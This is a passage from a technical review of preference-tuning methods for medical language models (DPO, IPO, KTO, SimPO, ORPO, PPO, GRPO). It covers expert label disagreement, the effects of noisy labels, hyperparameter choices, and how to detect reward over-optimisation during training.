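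These percentages compare the methods with each other and do not measure what share of DPO's reward fell on medical terms. The incorrect reports also came from the pairs built for FIRE-MPO, which may have favoured that method. Even so, DPO was far below chance on the words that decide whether a report is correct.

The next experiment used human-written references as the chosen answers. These were often short, while the model's answers were long and explanatory, and DPO taught the model to copy the references' length. The model also became better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but without a corresponding improvement in medical accuracy.

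The table shows the accuracy of the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B on two sets of questions about medical images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, and open questions need a free-text reply. All the trained versions had the same training objective.

| Training pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
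| Reference chosen over the model's own answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the reference's short style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Model's own answer with only the key phrase changed | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

On SLAKE's open questions, preference pairs with mismatched styles barely changed accuracy, while pairs made with small edits to the model's own answers raised it by nearly eight points. On VQA-RAD, pairs in the reference's style did best, and the edited answers slightly lowered accuracy on open questions. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues point out that VQA-RAD has very short answers, so the model's style and the reference's style differ less. The results are clearer evidence for matching the style of the two answers in a pair than for using the model's own style.

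FIRE-MPO builds preference pairs from edited answers. If the model's answer is wrong, another language model replaces only the wrong phrases, and the edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. If the answer is right, the editing model adds a plausible error to create the rejected version. Training then rewards only the phrases that differ. It also reverses the preference for a copy of the image with noise over the relevant area, which discourages the model from giving the right answer without the visual evidence. Training applies a KL penalty to each token.

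With HuatuoGPT-Vision, FIRE-MPO averaged 69.7 over three test sets and DPO averaged 64.5. With Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, the averages were 67.4 and 62.7. DPO's scores for HuatuoGPT-Vision are identical to those in the last row of the table, so DPO evidently used the edited pairs too. FIRE-MPO's 5.3-point advantage with that model must therefore come from its objective and the altered images. GPT-4o-mini helped build the question-answering pairs and also graded the answers, so physicians need to check the gains.

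Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in chest X-ray reports. When they used the original human-written reports as chosen answers, word overlap improved slightly, but clinical scores were lower than with versions rewritten in the model's style. To make these versions, their software lists the findings that the model missed, invented or got wrong, and GPT-4o uses the list to write the chosen report. Without that list, the trained model did worse than it had before preference tuning.

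### Asking physicians for reasons

Matching the style of two answers narrows what a model can learn from the pair. Another approach is to record why physicians prefer one of them. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 7,034 medical examples, which GPT-5.1 had selected from 103,575 user questions in public preference collections.

Each example came with two answers and a user's choice between them. Three physicians judged every pair again, and the majority decided the label. The physicians matched the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians therefore agreed with each other more often than with users, but only by 6 to 10 percentage points.

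GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each example, using the question, the two answers and the physicians' preference. A physician flagged incorrect criteria, clarified vague ones and pointed out missing checks. A second physician reviewed the changes, and the criteria went back for another round if the two disagreed. They settled 75.3% of the sets in one round, 15.4% in two and 9.3% in three.

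The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or just over five minutes and about $2.16 per example. If those hours include the three preference labels, the physicians had very little time to read two answers and check up to 20 criteria, so some reviews were probably superficial.

Lyu and colleagues used the criteria as checklist rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its score on HealthBench rose from 40.6% to 46.9% with GPT-5.1's drafts and to 51.0% with the physicians' edited versions. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the drafts produced most of the gain, raising the score from 5.2% to 21.2%, compared with 22.9% for the edited versions. The edits seem worthwhile overall, although the unedited drafts did better on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, at 85.3% against 81.7%.

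### How often experts disagree

Physicians also disagreed often in *MedSonor* (2026), a study of medical models that use clinical audio. Six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons, with ties as a third option. Pairs of physicians agreed 59.6% of the time on average, and all six agreed on only four comparisons. The two senior physicians agreed 52.9% of the time, less often than the junior ones did, though 18 comparisons are too few to conclude much about seniority.

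Asking experts for scores does not eliminate disagreement between them. For *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, 15 clinicians rated AI-generated health content on ten qualities, using a four-point scale with written guidance. Depending on the task, two clinicians gave exactly the same score 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. Merging the scores into broader categories raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

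Safety is especially hard to judge. In the data used by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, agreement between clinicians on which of two answers was safer had a kappa of only 0.31. The judge model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Some of this disagreement may come from pairs in which the answers are equally safe.

A developer could keep only the pairs on which every expert agrees. That would remove many mistakes, but experts also disagree because a question leaves out important facts or because they accept different levels of risk. Elhassan and colleagues note that the cases most relevant to safety are often the ones with the least agreement. A training set limited to unanimous pairs would therefore contain few of these cases.

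### What wrong labels do to training

A wrong label trains the model to favour the worse answer. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how this affects DPO and two related objectives, IPO and SLiC. It cites estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular general preference dataset, are wrong.

If a share ε of the labels is wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2ε of the total. Random errors average out in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping the same reliability takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as error-free labels would. Im and Li find that the amount of data needed grows at least this fast when the model does not clearly separate the two kinds of example in its internal representation.

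Developers rarely know ε, but they can estimate it from how often two experts agree. If each expert independently makes a mistake at rate ε when choosing between two answers, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Combining the two formulas gives a rough guide:

| Agreement between two experts | Implied share of wrong labels | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 times |
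| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 18% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 28% | 5 times |

At the 70% agreement in *ClinAlign*, a developer who collects one label per pair would need about 2.5 times as many pairs as with perfect labels. Taking the majority of three labels would cut the error rate to about 9% and the number of pairs to 1.5 times as many as with perfect labels. But it would take about 4.4 times as many labels, compared with 2.5 times for single labels. If questions are plentiful and mistakes are random, experts' time is better spent labelling more pairs once each.

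But mistakes are often not random. If most physicians prefer longer answers, more pairs will only reinforce that preference. The proof also assumes one-token answers and a limited number of training steps, so the table may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for long medical reports.

Im and Li tested their theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on data about two kinds of behaviour, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy held up with many more flipped labels when the model clearly separated the opposing examples; otherwise, it soon began to fall almost steadily. A smaller Llama model was more sensitive to wrong labels, and a version already trained to follow instructions was less sensitive.

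### Checks before training

Developers can find many of these problems before training. They should compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, count how often the longer one was chosen, and list who or what wrote each answer. In Savage and colleagues' pairs of GPT-4 and Llama 2 summaries, knowing which model wrote each summary was enough to predict every label.

A simple statistical model can combine these checks, much as Elhassan and colleagues did with clinicians' choices. The developer uses it to predict the chosen answer in held-out pairs from surface features alone, such as length, number of headings, warmth of tone and source. If it does much better than chance, a language model trained on the preference data could easily learn these features as a shortcut. The developer can then rewrite the answers in a common style or add pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer wins.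 The features need not be perfectly balanced, because some good answers need more words.

The developer should next check the training data for test questions, which would inflate the results. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues searched 600,361 training examples for word sequences that also appeared in their tests and removed 4,197 examples, or 0.7%. Nearly all came from public question collections, including 2,856 that matched questions in one exam dataset. A search for matching words can miss paraphrases, so the developer should also look for questions with similar meanings and keep all pairs about the same patient in either the training or the test data.

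Im and Li suggest measuring the distance between the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers. A small distance is a sign that wrong labels could do a lot of damage. The result depends on the model, so the developer has to repeat the measurement after switching models.

A second expert should label a random sample without seeing the first expert's choices. With 200 pairs and 70% agreement, the margin of error is about six points either way. The 18 shared comparisons in *MedSonor* left a range from 46% to 74%. The two experts should then discuss the pairs they labelled differently. If they were applying different standards, such as brevity and thoroughness, the developer needs to choose one and rewrite the instructions before paying for more labels.

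## Choosing the training objective and its settings

Once the preference pairs are ready, the developer chooses an objective, the formula that turns them into a number that training raises or lowers. DPO is a sensible start for a team with a few thousand pairs, with β (beta), its main setting, at 0.1. The alternatives are mostly useful when the data take another form, such as single thumbs-up labels or an automatic score. Published comparisons differ on which objective gives the best answers, and the settings can matter as much as the objective. Most of these comparisons are medical, and they cover models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

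### From a choice to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, links scores to choices. Suppose every answer y to a prompt has a reward r(y), a number for how good it is. The probability that a judge prefers one answer to another then depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number, here the gap between two rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

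The developer fits a reward model by adjusting it to make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability (all logarithms here are natural). A recorded choice to which the model gave a probability of 88% adds 0.13 to the loss, and one to which it gave 12% adds 2.1.

The model assumes that each answer has a single reward that all judges would agree on, apart from random error. When experts apply different standards, the fitted reward is a compromise that may suit none of them.

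### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The standard way to combine the reward with the KL penalty is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

A large β makes drift expensive and a small one makes it cheap. Finding the best policy for this objective takes a few lines. Write π(y) for the probability of an answer under the policy and ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. In these symbols, KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) over the policy's answers, so the objective is the average of

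r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y)) = −β [log π(y) − log(ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

The product ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution, opt(y). The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from opt. The policy has no influence on Z, and KL divergence is never below zero, a value it reaches only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

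opt(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

If two answers are equally probable under the reference model and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the best policy makes the better answer about 7.4 times as probable as the other when β is 0.1, but only 1.5 times as probable when β is 0.5.

Nobody can compute opt(y) directly, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this. Taking logarithms and rearranging the last formula gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

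r(y) = β log(opt(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in the place of opt and minimises the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected))])

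The quantity inside σ is the scaled margin. It compares how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer with how much it has raised that of the rejected one.

In theory, this loss and reinforcement learning lead to the same best policy if the experts' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs cover the possible answers well. A few thousand medical pairs cover far too few of those answers. The loss also does not measure KL divergence during training, so β influences how far the policy drifts but does not cap it.

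### One pair worked through

Suppose that before training, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −45 and the rejected answer −44, so the model slightly favours the rejected one. (Such low values are normal because a whole answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.) After some training, the chosen answer has risen to −42 and the rejected one has fallen to −50.

The chosen answer gained 3 and the rejected one lost 6, a difference of 9. With β at 0.1 the scaled margin is 0.9. The implied preference probability is σ(0.9), about 0.71, and the loss is −log 0.71, about 0.34. At the start the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

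The 0.71 is the probability that a judge with these implied rewards would prefer the chosen answer. It is only loosely related to how often the policy would write that answer. The policy's log-probabilities for the two answers now differ by 8, so it is about 3,000 times as likely to produce the chosen answer as the rejected one.

In DPO, a small β lets the policy move further from the reference model because the loss keeps pushing it to change for longer. In the example, the scaled margin has to reach about 2.9 to bring the implied preference to 95%. With β at 0.1, the difference in log-probability changes must therefore grow from 9 to about 29, whereas with β at 0.5 a difference of about 6 is enough.

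### Other losses for labelled answers

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it already is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead penalises the squared distance between the unscaled difference and a fixed target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. The difference in the example is 9, so further IPO training on that pair would shrink it. IPO suits a small set of pairs on which the experts all agree, because Bradley–Terry can represent a preference that is certain only with an infinite reward gap, and DPO keeps widening the margin towards it. A bounded margin may also help to protect calibration.

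Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Training pushes the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model above a baseline for good answers and below it for bad ones. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's overall drift from the reference model. A hospital where clinicians accept or discard drafted letters already produces such labels. If they accept 900 drafts and discard 100, the developer can give the discarded ones more weight. However, a clinician may discard a draft because the case was hard, and without a second answer to the same prompt, the label doesn't show what a better letter would contain.

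Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. It also requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin, γ (gamma). Averaging removes any advantage an answer gets from its length alone, but it can change which answer scores higher. If the chosen answer above has 30 tokens and the rejected one 40, their averages after training are −1.4 and −1.25. The rejected answer still scores higher under SimPO, although the pair would count as partly learned under DPO.

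Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also needs no reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a weighted penalty, which shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the answer's probability, usually averaged per token. If p is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the penalty before weighting is −log(4/5), or 0.22. *Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization* describes a system that uses ORPO by default to train models on pairs of likely and unlikely diagnoses. A team with no fine-tuned model might want the single stage, but it could not then check the SFT model before adding preferences.

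Developers can also keep DPO and add a likelihood term, the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight they choose. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer fell from −45 to −48 and the rejected one from −44 to −56, the difference would still be 9 and the loss still 0.34, though the chosen answer would have become 20 times less probable. The added term penalises that fall, and is part of the method that worked for Xu and colleagues in translation. It makes sense when an expert has written or corrected the chosen answers. If the chosen answer is just the less bad of two drafts, the term trains the model to imitate its mistakes.

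### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

All the losses so far use a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates new answers as it trains. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each batch of prompts, PPO samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts a KL penalty and raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected. It also clips the update, so that there is no further gain from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%.

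PPO uses a value model to judge whether an answer is better than expected. This model learns to predict the reward from a partly written answer. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds greatly to the computing load. It is the fourth model PPO needs, alongside the policy, reference model and reward model.

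*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites the compute used to train InstructGPT's largest models. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (each is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second) and PPO took 60. PPO also lowered scores on some public language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by mixing in further pretraining updates.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses a clinical adviser as its running example, recommends DPO for learning from accumulated feedback and PPO when the policy needs to explore during training. The adviser's safety checker produces a preference pair with every decision, which gives DPO a steady supply of data.

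### How GRPO compares answers

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the policy and uses their mean reward in place of a value model's estimate of the expected reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about a drug interaction, and a judge model scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.255.

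| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

Training makes the tokens of A and B more probable and those of D less probable, using PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. C has no direct effect, even if it is a good answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in reward into large advantages. If the rewards were 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the best answer's advantage would be 1.41, larger than A's in the table. The judge may have separated these answers by chance, yet the policy would still get a full-sized update. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of diagnosis in uncommon cases, subtracts the group mean from each reward to get the advantage but does not divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences in reward produce only tiny updates.

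If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With right-or-wrong scoring and four answers per group, this happens in 12.5% of groups when the model is right half the time, 66% when it is right nine times in ten, and 81% when it is right one time in twenty. With eight answers, the number used in *MedUPS*, the last two figures fall to 43% and 66%. Larger groups waste fewer prompts but require more answers to be generated and scored.

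Answer length also affects the training signal. In the version of the formula that Karouzos and colleagues give, each answer's contribution is divided by its number of tokens. An advantage of −1.57 therefore penalises each token of a 100-token answer ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token one. This lighter per-token penalty on long, bad answers is undesirable in a field where padding can hide the urgent advice.

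A team can also train on rankings, an option between single pairs and open-ended scoring. *RGPO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generated five chains of medical reasoning for each question, kept the best four and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on their order, using an extension of Bradley–Terry. Each ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons. To build the ranking, judge models scored each chain for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy, and the method multiplied the results, counting redundancy against the chain. A chain with no factual accuracy therefore scores zero, however complete it is. The quality of the ranking is still limited by the quality of the judge models' scores.

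### Data, computing and judges

| Method | Training data | Models needed | What the experts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO | Preference pairs | Policy, reference model | Judge each pair once |
| DPO with a likelihood term | Pairs with chosen answers worth imitating | Policy, reference model | Judge each pair and correct the chosen answer |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Policy, reference model | Mark each answer once, possibly during routine work |
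| SimPO or ORPO | Preference pairs | Policy | Judge each pair once |
| PPO | Pairs for the reward model, then prompts | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Judge pairs, then check new high-scoring answers |
| GRPO | Prompts and a way to score answers | Policy, reference model and often a judge model | Design the score and check what it rewards |

Dropping the reference model often saves less than the table suggests. A developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for every pair once, before DPO starts. Many teams also train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If the reference model is the starting point of this training, one copy of the large weights can serve both models.

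Access to qualified judges is usually a better reason to choose one method over another. *DrugReasoner*, an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts whether a drug will win approval, was trained with GRPO for 14,500 steps with four answers per prompt, which gives at least 58,000 answers to score. At a minute each, a pharmacologist would need about 970 hours, so GRPO in practice requires a program or a judge model. A program may be reliable for drug doses or billing codes. In *OraPO*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray model with a form of GRPO and a reward based on factual scoring of the report. If the only reliable judge is a busy specialist, DPO makes far better use of her time.

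### What direct comparisons found

*LDP* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest medical comparison of several losses. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to write colonoscopy reports, then applied DPO, SimPO or ORPO. Physicians rated the SFT model's reports 6.7 out of 10, compared with 7.2 after DPO, 6.7 after SimPO and 6.6 after ORPO.

The half-point gain is promising, but the published breakdown of the DPO model's score covers only four cases, and scores on those cases ranged from 6.0 to 8.5 across physicians and hospitals. The preference pairs also contrasted real doctors' reports with the untuned model's output, so much of what the model learned may have been style.

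Zhou and colleagues argue that SimPO's length averaging suppressed necessary clinical detail, citing falls in two word-overlap scores. That explanation is weak, because one of those scores fell from 0.527 to 0.524 after SimPO but fell further, to 0.520, after DPO. Their ORPO result is more useful to a team hoping to skip SFT. ORPO applied directly to the base model scored 0.469 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.642 for SFT alone.

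On general tasks, the choice of loss made less difference unless training broke down. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods on small models. With Llama 3.2 3B, five of them scored between 6.23 and 6.62 out of 10, with SimPO highest, while the untuned model scored 6.33. ORPO scored only 2.12. A drop that large suggests an unsuitable setup rather than a slightly worse loss, though ORPO also scored well below the others on another model.

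Refinements to DPO have also given small gains. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs for medical formulas, then built preference pairs from its faulty programs. The SFT model scored 54.39%. Three existing DPO variants scored lower, at 50.84%, 52.33% and 54.25%. A new variant that weights pairs by difficulty reached 55.34%, a gain of less than one point from a second training stage.

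GRPO has produced both the largest gains and some outright failures. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested agents that reason over electronic health records and reported two average scores for each model. Qwen3 4B scored 30.6 and 19.9 after SFT, 34.0 and 8.3 after DPO, and 47.4 and 35.8 after GRPO. GRPO also led for most of the larger Qwen3 models. DPO's effect was erratic. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut one score from 52.5 to 25.3 and raised the other from 31.8 to 45.2, so a team that reported only one score could have concluded either that DPO helped or that it hurt, depending on which score it chose.

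*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) compared GRPO, SFT and DPO on clinical question answering. GRPO beat the other two on all three reported measures for two models, of 3 and 3.8 billion parameters. Its reward combined a judge model's score, the overlap of medical concepts with a reference answer, and a penalty for padding and repetition. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO collapsed in every configuration tested. DPO did not collapse with that model, but it scored lower than SFT on the first measure (0.630 against 0.775).

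Mathematics offers a cleaner test of how the amount of data matters, since software can check the answers. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared the methods on a standard set of problems:

| Training examples | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 67–71% | 49% |
| 500 | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| 7,500 | 72% | 78% | 48% |

The paper attributes GRPO's fall to groups with identical rewards. As training went on, more groups contained only correct answers to problems the model had already solved, while groups for unsolved problems contained only wrong ones. DPO avoids this because each pair contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. On harder competition problems, every method scored 0%. DPO's lead at 100 examples is encouraging for small domain-specific datasets, but a preference between two clinical summaries is much less certain than the answer to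 an equation.

### Settings in published work

A team first needs to set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and β.

| Study and task | Settings | How the developers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, medical images | DPO: learning rate 10⁻⁷, 3 epochs. SFT: 2 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | Separate searches for SFT and DPO on a validation set |
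| Zhou and colleagues, colonoscopy reports | DPO: β 0.1, learning rate 10⁻⁶. SFT: 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Tested several LoRA sizes; used one β and one rate for DPO |
| *Ontology Concept Overlap*, clinical questions | DPO: β 0.1, learning rate 10⁻⁵. GRPO: 10⁻⁵ for the smaller models, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 7-billion one, four answers per prompt | Different GRPO and SFT rates by model size |
| *DrugReasoner*, drug approval | GRPO: learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶, 14,500 steps, four answers per prompt | Library defaults for settings not listed |

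The DPO learning rates differ by a factor of 100. Kim and colleagues used a DPO rate one-twentieth of their SFT rate, and Zhou and colleagues used one two-hundredth. In the clinical question study, by contrast, the listed DPO rate was twice the 7-billion-parameter model's SFT rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Results for each method depend partly on how well it was tuned, so this higher rate may be part of the reason DPO did so much worse than SFT on that model, particularly as the DPO figure comes from a single run.

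*StatLLaMA* tried GRPO before settling on DPO. From the same SFT model, GRPO scored 39.85 on one benchmark with one set of settings and 35.32 with another, while DPO scored 40.27. The gap between the two GRPO runs was more than ten times the gap between the better one and DPO.

The usual β of 0.1 is a convention and may not be right for medicine. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that varied β on two kinds of general preference data. When the chosen and rejected answers were close in reward, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. When they were far apart, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%. This suggests using a small β for pairs that differ in one word and a larger one for pairs with a random wrong answer. A domain team should test this before relying on it, because swapping "left" for "right" barely changes the text but can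 completely change its meaning for a surgeon.

SimPO is even more sensitive to its settings. Fan and colleagues found that reducing γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on closely matched pairs but barely changed it on widely separated ones. SimPO's β is also on a different scale from DPO's. Fan and colleagues used 2 and 10, so a developer who switches from DPO cannot keep a β of 0.1. Their own loss replaces β and γ with a single target, which the developer sets from the distribution of gaps before training.

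The number of pairs varies even more than the learning rate. Savage and colleagues used 300 to 4,500 examples per clinical task, while *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) lists preference sets of 103,000 and 141,000 samples. The larger set comes from two general-purpose collections.

A small search is practical. Three learning rates and two values of β make six DPO runs, which would take about 16 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Savage and colleagues reported for 1,000 steps on summaries. The developer should run a separate search for SFT, as Kim and colleagues did, and choose the best model by comparing answers to held-out prompts. The developer cannot use training loss to choose, because it depends on β. The pair in the worked example has a loss of 0.34 when β is 0.1 and 0.01 when β is 0.5, although the policy's answers are the same. A judge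 model can narrow six candidates to two, so the experts need to make only one blinded comparison.

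## Detecting over-optimisation during training

The metrics that training software plots by default are poor indicators of over-optimisation. The loss can keep falling, and the margin between chosen and rejected answers can keep widening, while the model's own answers get worse. To detect this, a developer has to save copies of the model (checkpoints) during training and compare the answers they generate. Metrics that are easier to measure, such as the probability of the chosen answers, help to show when to compare checkpoints.

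The experiments behind this advice were all non-clinical. Most involved summaries of Reddit posts, general chat, stories or customer service, with policies of 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus a random error. Training towards high scores then favours both good answers and answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. If quality and error have equal variance, only half of each gain in the score is a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues point out that such well-behaved random error slows the improvement but can't make quality fall.

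Quality falls when the proxy consistently errs in one direction on answers unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on examples where longer answers were better. It keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra words no longer help. Lengthening a discharge summary from 100 to 200 words might add a missing drug, but lengthening it from 600 to 1,200 might make that drug hard to find. If the experts compared only short summaries, the proxy could reward both changes.

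### The first measured curves

Experts can't judge answers at every step of a training run, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 preference pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policy never trained on. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

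The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

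With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of 6.25 with about 1,400 answers per prompt. A developer doesn't need to hit this peak exactly, because any divergence between 4 and 9 keeps at least 96% of the best gain. At a divergence of 25, however, the whole gain is gone, even though the proxy score typically keeps rising up to that point.

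The same a and b would put the reinforcement learning peak at a KL divergence of about 3,000, so each method needs its own fitted constants. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method doesn't indicate a suitable limit for the other.

The study also found that larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold model stood in for human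 judges, so the curves leave out the mistakes that those judges make.

### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

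√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once the KL divergence K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data contain too little information to support further gains, and more drift only adds risk. The allowance for drift should therefore grow slowly, in proportion to log M. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.9 to 9.2, which justifies about a third more KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 15%.

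A developer can't use log M itself as a KL limit, because the full formula also depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. That quantity is unknown in practice.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, and still fitted well when noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human preferences.

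### The same hump without a reward model

DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. SLiC's loss is zero once the margin passes a threshold. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

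With all three objectives, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer who saved only the final model would have missed the best one.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO degraded less than the other two objectives and showed little or no decline with the largest model. This supports using IPO's bounded margin, at least for summaries.

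Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. Suppose the data contain two judgements of the same pair of answers, with one physician preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give both almost nothing and put nearly all its probability on answer C, which no physician has seen. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the probability could move to many unseen answers like C.

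Over-optimisation was not visible in the standard training metrics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly tracked the win rate. Adding a length correction to DPO did not prevent over-optimisation.

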